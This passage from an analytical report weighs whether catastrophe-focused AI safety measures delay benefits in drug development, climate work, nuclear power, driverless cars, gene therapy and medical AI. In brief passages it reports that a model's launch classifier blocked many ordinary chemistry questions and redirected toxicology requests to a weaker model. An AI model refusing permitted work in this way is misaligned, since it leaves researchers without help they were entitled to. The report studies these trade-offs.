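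For some diseases, it also takes a long time to find out whether a drug works. Doctors can see psoriasis clearing within 16 weeks. Lung fibrosis progresses more slowly and unevenly, so a convincing trial needs a year. A cancer trial that measures survival can take much longer. If a drug's benefit is small, the trial also needs more patients to distinguish it from chance. A more effective drug could therefore have a quicker trial, so better models might eventually save time here too.

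The need to raise money can delay a drug that is otherwise ready. Fifteen months passed between the publication of rentosertib's phase 2a results and the first dose in phase 3, which cancelled out much of the time AI had saved in discovery. Insilico had to prepare a much larger trial, and for part of that period it was also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. It's unclear how much of the gap was due to fundraising.

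A pill is usually easier to make than an antibody such as GB-0895, which a company has to produce in living cells. The company must also show that the drug from its factory matches the one it tested. For gene and cell therapies, building manufacturing capacity can take longer than designing the therapy.

### Trial rules are older than AI

American trial rules were a response to drug disasters. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs work. These are ordinary product rules, and they apply whether the molecule came from a chemist, a computer or an accident.

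AI developers acknowledge that much of the delay is outside their control. OpenAI says its life-science models should not replace real-world validation, and Anthropic blames policy and operational bottlenecks. Anthropic benefits from saying this because it makes the company's block on drug design look less harmful. But it wants to sell AI to drug companies, so it also has a reason to exaggerate what its models can achieve. On balance, the admission is credible, and it fits the trial timetables.

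Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases within five to ten years is hard to reconcile with the time that trials and review take. If trials take seven years and review takes one, a drug for which discovery starts today would meet even the ten-year deadline only if discovery took less than two years.

### How trials could go faster

The pandemic showed how much of the time can be avoided. Regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Tens of thousands of volunteers signed up within months, and the virus was spreading so widely that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Few other trials have all these advantages, but companies and regulators can copy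 some of the methods.

One proposal is to run more platform trials, which test several drugs at once against a shared control group and add or drop drugs as results arrive. Hospitals don't have to set up a new trial for each drug. Britain's RECOVERY trial started in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill COVID-19 patients. It kept paperwork short and recruited patients as part of ordinary hospital care.

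Regulators can also approve a drug based on an earlier sign that it works, known as a surrogate endpoint. The FDA has had a formal route for this since 1992, when HIV drugs were urgently needed. The amount of HIV in the blood predicted patients' health well. The approach can go wrong when the surrogate is a weaker predictor. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although the evidence that it helped patients think or remember was disputed. Its maker abandoned it less than three years later.

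Other reforms would cut duplicated work. One ethics committee could approve a trial for all the hospitals taking part, and regulators could rely more on each other's reviews. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is entirely in China, and the FDA has been reluctant to approve drugs on evidence from a single foreign country, so American patients may have to wait for another trial.

Reforms like these could save far more time than most labs lose when a model becomes unavailable. Cutting trials from seven years to six would make each drug available 52 weeks sooner, which is 20 times the delay in the basic calculation. It would also help drugs developed without AI. The main risk is that a shorter trial misses a rare side effect or leads regulators to approve a drug that doesn't work, so the best reforms save time on setup and recruitment without reducing the evidence.

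### If trials stop being the bottleneck

Reforms that speed up drug trials would strengthen the case against restricting AI models. Suppose the company in Section 1, which has forty untested molecules, could test twenty a year instead of two. It would test them all in two years, and after that its pace would depend on how quickly it could find good candidates. Access to the best model could then become its main constraint.

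AI might help speed up trials. Insilico already uses software to predict trial outcomes, and Anthropic wants Claude to run the whole development process. Companies could use models to find eligible patients, write applications and check safety data. If they do, a restriction on frontier models could slow trials as well as discovery. For example, safety reports discuss toxicology, one of the subjects on which Fable 5 redirects requests to a weaker model.

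Access to the best model would determine how soon new drugs arrive only if trials sped up enough to absorb the additional candidates. If AI produced ten times as many candidates while trials stayed as slow as they are now, the queue would grow and losing a few weeks of discovery would matter even less, unless the best model was also better at choosing which candidates to test.

The published timetables for GB-0895 and rentosertib suggest that large companies are still years from that point. Small companies, especially those working on rare diseases, could reach it sooner, and they are also the most likely to struggle with the vetting for a restricted model.

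## Weather, energy and nuclear power: what delays climate benefits

New drugs have to go through clinical trials, but most climate uses of AI don't need a regulator's approval. A weather service can switch to a better model as soon as it trusts the forecasts, and a factory can install fuel-saving software within a month. If fear of AI catastrophe were slowing climate work, the delay should be easier to spot than in medicine.

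Energy companies mostly report other obstacles, such as poor data, untrained staff and slow construction. The history of nuclear power gives critics of AI safety a stronger argument, because fear of disaster helped hold back that low-carbon technology.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the clearest success so far. Conventional forecasts use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather to predict conditions a few hours ahead from current ones, and repeats the prediction step to forecast further ahead.

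The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. On February 25, 2025, ECMWF (2025) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System into daily use. The system beats leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. That July, ECMWF (2025) added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time. If 40 of the 51 predict strong winds on Thursday, a grid operator can rely on wind farms with more confidence and keep fewer gas plants on standby.

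ECMWF still runs its physics-based system alongside its AI model. The AI model uses a coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart, and was trained on weather records reconstructed partly with physics-based models.

ECMWF published experimental AI forecasts in October 2023, about 16 months before its model went into daily use. Testing and improving the model probably took up most of that time. Safety measures for frontier models had no obvious effect on the timing, because ECMWF's model is much smaller. ECMWF says it has 229 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

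### Grids, buildings and factories

A power line can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, because the air cools it. Many operators use a fixed limit that assumes bad conditions. With sensors and AI forecasts, they can raise the limit when the weather allows. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, says in *Energy and AI* (2025) that AI could free "huge amounts" of transmission capacity without new lines. According to the trade magazine OGN's *Digital Transformation*, the added capacity would exceed the growth in demand from data centers.

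AI can also find faults on the grid before they cause blackouts. Sustainability Magazine's *IEA* reports that such systems can cut outages by 30–50%, and that AI control of heating and cooling could save 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year worldwide. That is more than half of what all data centers used in 2025. In factories, AI adjusts temperatures, fuel mixes and timing. IEA (2026) estimates that these tools could save industry 8 exajoules a year by 2035. Savings across all the uses it counted would total 13.5 exajoules, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use.

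Most of these savings are still potential. The IEA describes the successes so far as individual case studies, and the reasons they haven't spread vary by use.

Part of the problem on the grid is that many utilities earn a regulated return on what they spend on equipment. Suppose a utility may earn 9% on its investments. A new $100 million line would earn it $9 million in the first year. If $10 million of software could free up the same capacity, the utility would earn at most $0.9 million from it, and perhaps nothing if the regulator treats software as a running cost. Shareholders would therefore prefer the line, even though customers would be better off with the software.

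Utilities also keep their data in old, separate systems. Only 10% of the world's electricity consumption is in places with open data policies. Cybersecurity rules limit what operators can share and whether they can let AI control equipment in real time. These rules slow some uses of AI, but they exist to stop hackers from cutting off power and would apply to any software.

Equipment in buildings is often too old to connect to a network. About 43% of electricity meters are smart meters, compared with only 10–15% of gas meters. Landlords may also have little reason to pay for better controls when tenants pay the energy bills.

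Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their biggest barrier to adopting AI. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI specialists in utilities, oil, gas and mining was 40% lower than in industries such as finance and education.

Better software can't help a wind farm that has no connection to the grid, and better wind forecasts don't shorten the wait for one. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken about five years from its connection request to the start of operation.

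### New materials

AI could do more for the climate by finding better materials for batteries, solar cells and carbon capture. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals. Other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently, which suggests that many of the predictions were sound. But a stable crystal isn't necessarily useful, and most of these have only been predicted, not made.

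Perovskites, a family of crystals that can make solar panels more efficient, show how much work follows a discovery. Japanese researchers built the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, but the British company Oxford PV didn't sell panels commercially until 2024. In between, engineers had to stop the material from breaking down in heat and moisture, then learn to make it in large sheets. As with drugs, finding a candidate sooner helps only a little if testing and manufacturing take just as long. AI may speed up those stages too, but companies would still have to build factories.

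### How much carbon AI could save, and how much it emits

The best-known estimate of AI's climate benefits comes from the IEA's *AI and climate change*. It covers existing uses and assumes that companies and households adopt them widely.

| | CO₂ per year, million tonnes |
|---|---|
| All fuel burned worldwide, 2024 | 35,000 |
| Data centers, 2024 | 180 |
| Data centers in 2035, central projection | About 350 |
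| Data centers in 2035, if AI grows much faster | Nearly 500 |
| Possible savings from existing AI uses in 2035 | 1,400 |

The savings would be four times data centers' emissions in the central projection, so about a quarter of the hoped-for adoption would offset all data centers. The emissions figures also include data centers' ordinary work, such as storing photos and streaming video, so they overstate the emissions from AI.

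But the IEA's estimate describes what could happen, and the agency says there is currently "no momentum" to ensure that these uses spread. It warns that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. People may also use some of the savings to consume more. If driverless cars are cheap and pleasant, some bus passengers will switch to them. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any breakthrough that AI might help scientists make, such as a much cheaper battery.

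Forecasts of data center emissions are uncertain too. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers' electricity use will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video and AI agents can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

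These numbers allow a rough estimate of how a delay would affect emissions. Suppose the savings grow steadily until they reach 1,400 million tonnes a year in 2035. If the same savings came a year later, the world would emit an extra 1,400 million tonnes by then, or about two weeks of current emissions. That loss would be real and hard to make up, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

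### Has a catastrophe-focused measure delayed any of this?

The search found no documented case of safety regulation or concern about AI risk delaying climate benefits, but it covered only the IEA's reports, two surveys of energy companies and news about data centers. It didn't include interviews with climate start-ups or a systematic check of abandoned projects, so it could easily have missed a small company that gave up without publicity.

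The published answers to the IEA's survey include cost, skills, data protection and resistance to change. They don't include AI regulation, but it could be included under "other", so the survey is helpful but not decisive.

In a survey by the consultancy Grant Thornton (2026), 57% of energy leaders cited governance or compliance barriers to explain why AI had underperformed, which gives critics more support. Those barriers could include privacy law, cybersecurity rules or a company's own approval process. Grant Thornton sells advice on such problems. In the same survey, 30% said that changes in regulation were the biggest outside pressure to adopt AI, so rules seem to encourage adoption as well as hinder it.

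Fable 5's launch classifier is the closest thing to an example of a safety measure delaying climate work. It blocked many ordinary chemistry questions, so it may well have blocked some from people working on batteries or carbon capture. They could still get answers from Opus 4.8, and nobody seems to have reported a delayed project. The 19-day shutdown in June affected climate researchers along with everyone else.

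A limit on frontier AI will matter more to the climate than it does now if general-purpose models start designing batteries or running grids. The IEA notes that scientists and grid operators already use language models to search through data and documents.

### Why Americans oppose data centers

Opposition to data centers has become a much more visible obstacle to AI. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building a data center locally, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to one has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

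Not all of this opposition comes from fear of AI catastrophe. In a follow-up survey in April, half of the opponents of local data centers mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reported that 22% raised quality-of-life concerns such as traffic and property values, 14% disliked or distrusted AI, and 12% worried about jobs. The 14% may include both people who fear a catastrophe and people who simply dislike chatbots.

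Other evidence supports this. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed several polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition to data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. People disagree about which harm matters most. A poll reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) found that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices, which surprised the professor who ran it.

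Disputes over data centers are often local. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers to protect air, drinking water and public health. In a heavily Republican county in Utah, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project because of its tax breaks and its possible effects on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes demonstrations in Johor, Malaysia, over water use.

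Local governments have started to act before developers propose a data center. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that officials were using temporary bans to gain time to write rules on land, water and electricity. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 90% of comments on data centers at public meetings are negative. However, people who are content with a project have less reason to attend.

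Local data center bans have delayed little capacity so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. That count excludes projects developers never proposed because they expected local opposition. Even so, the effect on climate tools is probably small, since many of them need little computing power. Fewer data centers would also lower emissions from electricity use.

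One proposal does mix local complaints with fear of catastrophe. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reported that Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". It would also require protection for jobs, electricity bills and the climate before construction could resume.

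The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers defines them broadly enough to include any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and uses liquid cooling. Some supercomputers that American national laboratories use for climate research fit that description, so the bill could delay their replacements. WRTV judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

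### What nuclear power lost

Nuclear power is the best precedent for the view that fear of AI will lead to deaths. Reactors produce almost no carbon dioxide or smoke, and they were spreading quickly in the early 1970s. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, governments tightened their rules, and some closed working reactors.

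In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing coal and gas. Chernobyl, by far the deadliest nuclear accident, killed about 30 people within months. United Nations agencies expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, though some estimates are much higher.

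Economists have also studied what happened when reactors closed.

- After Fukushima, Germany shut down much of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.
- In Japan, electricity prices rose after the country's reactors closed, so people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi attributed at least 1,280 deaths to this between 2011 and 2014, in cities with under a third of the population.
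- In the 1980s, the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two nuclear plants over safety concerns and used more coal. Edson Severnini found that babies born in the places with the most added pollution weighed less.

In a much larger estimate, Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths if it had kept growing, and getting cheaper, at its early pace. Few technologies keep up their early growth for decades, so this is better read as an upper limit.

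### What made reactors expensive

Critics of regulation blame safety rules for making reactors too expensive to build, and they are partly right. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident took much longer and cost much more than earlier ones, and new requirements forced builders to redo finished work.

But reactor orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the collapse. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but that growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer new plants. High interest rates made it more expensive to borrow for a project that might take ten years. Safety rules were also getting stricter before the accident, especially after a serious fire at an Alabama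 plant in 1975, so regulation may have contributed to the cancellations.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that safety rules alone don't explain the rise in nuclear costs. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published a study of the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose sharply in the United States, rose much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. South Korea kept building similar designs with experienced teams, while American utilities ordered many different designs.

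A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that more than half of the increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, had more than doubled by 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. Soft expenses are hard to separate from the cost of safety rules, however, because inspections and paperwork also take up engineers' and supervisors' time.

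Lost expertise made delays and cost overruns worse. The American nuclear industry had started almost no new reactors in the three decades before Georgia Power and its partners began building two at the Vogtle plant. Builders began before the detailed design was complete, and the reactors' supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The second reactor opened in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate.

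Fear and regulation were probably a major cause of nuclear power's decline in the United States and the main cause of the shutdowns in Germany, but they don't fully explain the loss of nuclear power worldwide.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reactor rules, like catastrophe-focused AI measures, aim to prevent rare disasters. In both cases, accidents get far more attention than deaths caused by the lack of a useful technology. Nobody could prove that the extra coal smoke from Germany's nuclear phase-out had killed any particular person, and the victims of an AI rule that delayed a cure might be just as hard to identify. Nuclear power also shows that a rule can do more damage than intended if it changes halfway through a ten-year project.

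The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for current AI laws. An American company can't build or run a nuclear reactor without a license, but it can release an AI model in California without a regulator's approval. Stricter proposals, such as California's SB 27, would make AI regulation more like nuclear regulation.

Losses from a delay might also be easier to recover in AI than in nuclear power. When a country stops building reactors, its welders retire and its suppliers close. Technology companies are now trying to revive the industry to power their data centers, and their agreements for small modular reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts a year later, but the IEA expects the first of these reactors to start only around 2030. AI developers would keep their models and most of their staff through a short delay, and could train a new model within months. A ban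 lasting decades might do the same kind of damage to AI that nuclear power suffered.

Nuclear power and AI differ most in their risks. Reactors have been running for about 70 years, and even the worst accident had limits, so we can say that fear of nuclear power killed more people than nuclear accidents did. We have no such record for AI systems much more capable than people, and the disasters that worry safety advocates could be far larger than Chernobyl. The nuclear example shows that too much caution can be deadly, but we can't use it to work out how cautious to be about AI.

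AI companies also have a selfish reason to avoid accidents, because an accident at one company could lead governments to restrict the others. Germany closed reactors because of the Fukushima disaster in Japan, at a plant that no German company ran.

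## Driverless cars, gene therapy and medical AI: whether trust must come first

People who say that safety work speeds up AI argue that preventing a serious accident brings the benefits sooner, even if the work delays the launch, because lost trust leads to bans or disuse. They have in mind reactions like Germany's closure of reactors after an accident in Japan.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls regulation the "foundation" of innovation. One of its examples is aviation. In 1959, an American or Canadian passenger faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. After decades of stricter rules, the odds in the US and EU have fallen to about 1 in 29 million. But engines and navigation also improved, and passenger numbers were already growing quickly in the 1950s, when flying was far more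 dangerous. Strict rules didn't stop aviation from thriving, but it's harder to show that the industry needed them to attract passengers.

The trust argument would fail if accidents usually led to short or narrow restrictions, because the safety work could then cause more delay than it prevented. It would also fail if people readily used tools they said they distrusted, or if they trusted unsafe tools as much as safe ones.

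### Cruise and Waymo after October 2023

In August 2023, California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

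Cruise's first accounts of the crash left out the dragging. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. It later paid federal fines over its crash reports. General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash may not have been the only reason it stopped.

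Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits. In March 2024 California let it expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. Waymo says its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 a week in April 2025.

An earlier death had a similar result. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo opened a paid service in the same part of Arizona nine months after the death.

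Each accident badly damaged the company responsible but hardly slowed its main rival, so these cases don't support the claim that one accident sets back a whole technology. Riders in Austin still had to wait about 17 months, from when Cruise's cars left in October 2023 until Waymo opened to the public there in March 2025.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in 841 more crashes that injured someone. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

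Waymo chose the method and publishes the results, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

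| | Injury crashes compared with human drivers, to June 2026 (Waymo) | All police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |

The two sets of figures cover different crashes and periods, so they needn't match. Waymo also raises its estimate for human drivers to account for unreported injury crashes and because its cars spend more time in the riskier parts of each city. The close agreement on injuries overall is reassuring, but the gap in San Francisco suggests that the results for single cities depend heavily on the method.

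Neither study settles whether the cars prevent deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo has driven. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update could also introduce a danger that past mileage doesn't reveal.

It's also impossible to say whether Cruise was more dangerous than Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's, but only Waymo published its mileage. Companies still don't have to report how far their cars drive. Requiring this would cost little and let regulators distinguish careful companies from careless ones, which could keep the next suspension narrow.

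### Where good safety figures haven't been enough

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one, and 61% said they would be afraid to. Waymo has grown anyway. It operates in only a few cities, and 13% of American drivers is about 30 million people, so it can fill its cars without the trust of most drivers.

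The majority's view matters more when politicians decide whether to allow driverless cars. In early 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to allow commercial driverless services outside New York City because the legislature didn't support it. State law still required a person at the wheel. In 2025, Boston councillors backed by the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, proposed requiring a human operator in every driverless car. Better crash statistics won't persuade people whose main concern is drivers' jobs.

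Small incidents can also provoke political opposition. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reported that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, a city supervisor sought to let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If he is right, a company can't earn permission to operate just by making its cars several times safer than human drivers.

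### The cost of waiting for better cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND tried to estimate how holding driverless cars back until they were nearly perfect would affect the number of road deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved, how quickly people adopted them and how much people drove. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures.

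In the first scenario, companies start selling the cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. Experience on the road makes them about 90% safer by 2035, and they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Launching early saved more lives over the long term in every future the researchers examined.

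This is the best numerical case for accepting imperfect AI. But the model assumes people will keep buying the cars however many crashes they cause. Kalra said a backlash after a single crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to launch was probably between the two dates.

Even if a backlash could lead to a permanent ban before the cars had saved anyone, RAND's figures imply that an early launch would save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a ban was above 47%. On these numbers, a 20-year wait is very hard to defend.

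A one-year wait is much easier to defend. The 520,000 lives lost by waiting 20 years average about 26,000 a year. If an extra year of safety work reduced the chance of a permanent ban by 2.4 percentage points, it would save as many lives as the delay lost. For a five-year ban, the reduction would have to be 20 points, which is a lot to expect from one year's work.

The answer therefore depends mainly on how long the backlash would last and how widely it would spread. California's suspension covered one company, and Waymo's service kept growing, which favors an early launch. But one state agency could have stopped both companies in October 2023. Waymo's history fits neither of RAND's scenarios. It spent 11 years on development before it opened a driverless service to the public, then started in one city and expanded slowly. Its cars now far exceed the 10% safety threshold, and it reached that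 level without waiting until 2040.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy is the usual example of a medical field that lost years because of an accident. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disease that stops the body from clearing ammonia. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers infused him with a modified adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, to carry a working gene into his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

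Investigators found that the team had broken its own rules by giving Gelsinger the infusion when his ammonia level was too high. The team also hadn't properly reported liver side effects in earlier patients. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. The trial's leader, James Wilson, had a stake in a company that could profit from the work.

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute. The National Institutes of Health then asked other researchers about trials using the same kind of virus and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had promptly reported only 39 of them. Regulators tightened their monitoring, and many investors lost interest.

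A second setback came from a French trial that had given working immune systems to babies born without them. In 2002 and 2003, doctors found that some of the children had developed leukemia, because the virus used to deliver the treatment gene had inserted it next to a gene that can drive cancer. The FDA temporarily stopped 27 American trials of related treatments.

The first US approvals came in 2017, for Kymriah in August and Luxturna in December. Kymriah reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack leukemia, and Luxturna treats an inherited form of blindness. Much of the 18-year gap between Gelsinger's death and these approvals would have occurred even without the loss of trust.

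Researchers had been testing gene therapies in people since 1990, and none had come close to approval by 1999. In 1995, an expert panel for the National Institutes of Health concluded that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. It criticized researchers for overselling the field and recommended more basic science. The leukemia cases were also a scientific failure, since nobody yet knew how to control where those viruses inserted their genes. Gene therapy didn't advance much faster elsewhere. China approved one for cancer in 2003, though few researchers in other countries found the evidence convincing. The EU approved its first in 2012, but hardly anyone bought it, and its maker later withdrew it.

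Luxturna's timeline helps separate the causes of delay. In 2001 its developers reported that the approach had restored sight in dogs. They first treated a person in 2007, and testing and review took the next ten years. Lost trust could explain part of the six-year gap before the first human trial, but the researchers also had to manufacture the treatment and check its safety in that time. Lost trust can't explain most of the ten years that followed. It seems plausible that it delayed Luxturna by two or three years, though this is a judgment, not a measurement. Other treatments may have been delayed longer if they lost their funding.

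Researchers also used some of the lost time to improve the science. After his trials stopped, Wilson's laboratory looked for safer viruses and found several new adeno-associated viruses. One of them carries the gene in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants. Researchers might have taken longer to find that virus if they had continued to favor the older ones.

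Gene therapy still fits the trust argument better than driverless cars do, because one death affected researchers who had nothing to do with it. Prevention would also have caused little delay, since the trial would have paused for only weeks or months if the Pennsylvania team had followed its existing rules. Cruise could have told regulators about the dragging on the first day. In both cases, concealment turned an accident into a scandal, and honest reporting would hardly have slowed the work.

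A mature field may recover faster from a setback. In 2025, two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. That July, its maker stopped all American shipments at the FDA's request. About a week later, the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk. Other gene therapies had by then helped thousands of people, so doctors and regulators had good reason to treat the deaths as a problem with one product.

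### Does approval make patients more willing?

Medical AI hasn't had an accident as famous as Gelsinger's death. The trust argument here is that patients and doctors will hesitate to use AI tools until someone they trust has checked them. Researchers have tested this with experiments that vary what people know about a tool.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI model would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of hypothetical visits and chose one from each. The researchers randomly varied how well the AI performed, who had approved it, what data it was trained on and whether a clinician was present.

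| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | 33 |
| AI about as good as a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | 25 |
| Clinician present | 18 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population, compared with no information | 12 |
| FDA approval | 11 |
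| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group | 11 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 8 |

Approval clearly helped, but people cared about performance three times as much. That comparison may understate the value of approval in real life. Approval added 11 points even though participants already knew how well the AI performed, while real patients have to rely on a company's claims or a regulator's judgment. The private Mayo Clinic certificate worked as well as FDA approval, so the check doesn't have to come from a government.

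Both visits in every pair in the experiment used AI, so participants could not choose a visit without it. The results show which kind of AI participants preferred, but not how many more people would use AI if the FDA approved it.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In one part of the study, patients saw one label at a time and rated how likely they were to use the device. They trusted it more and were more inclined to use it when the label included information about regulatory approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight or an advantage over usual care. Information about how the company would manage safety problems had less effect.

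That last result complicates the trust argument. Because approval reassured patients more than a description of the safety work did, a company might gain more from a certificate than from the precautions themselves. People can also trust unreliable tools. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes three experiments in which participants judged answers to medical questions from doctors and an AI system. The researchers had sorted the AI's answers by accuracy, and participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers. If patients can't spot bad advice, safety may affect their trust only after a failure becomes public.

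Distrust can also stop a project that has broken no rules. For *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, Duong, Plage and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 34 Australians about what would make them comfortable with AI in healthcare. They note that several health data projects met legal and ethical standards but failed because of public backlash. England's care.data program is an example. It would have pooled family doctors' records for research, but more than a million people opted out, and the health service abandoned it in 2016. Medical AI depends on such data, so this kind of distrust can delay a tool years before it is offered to any patient.

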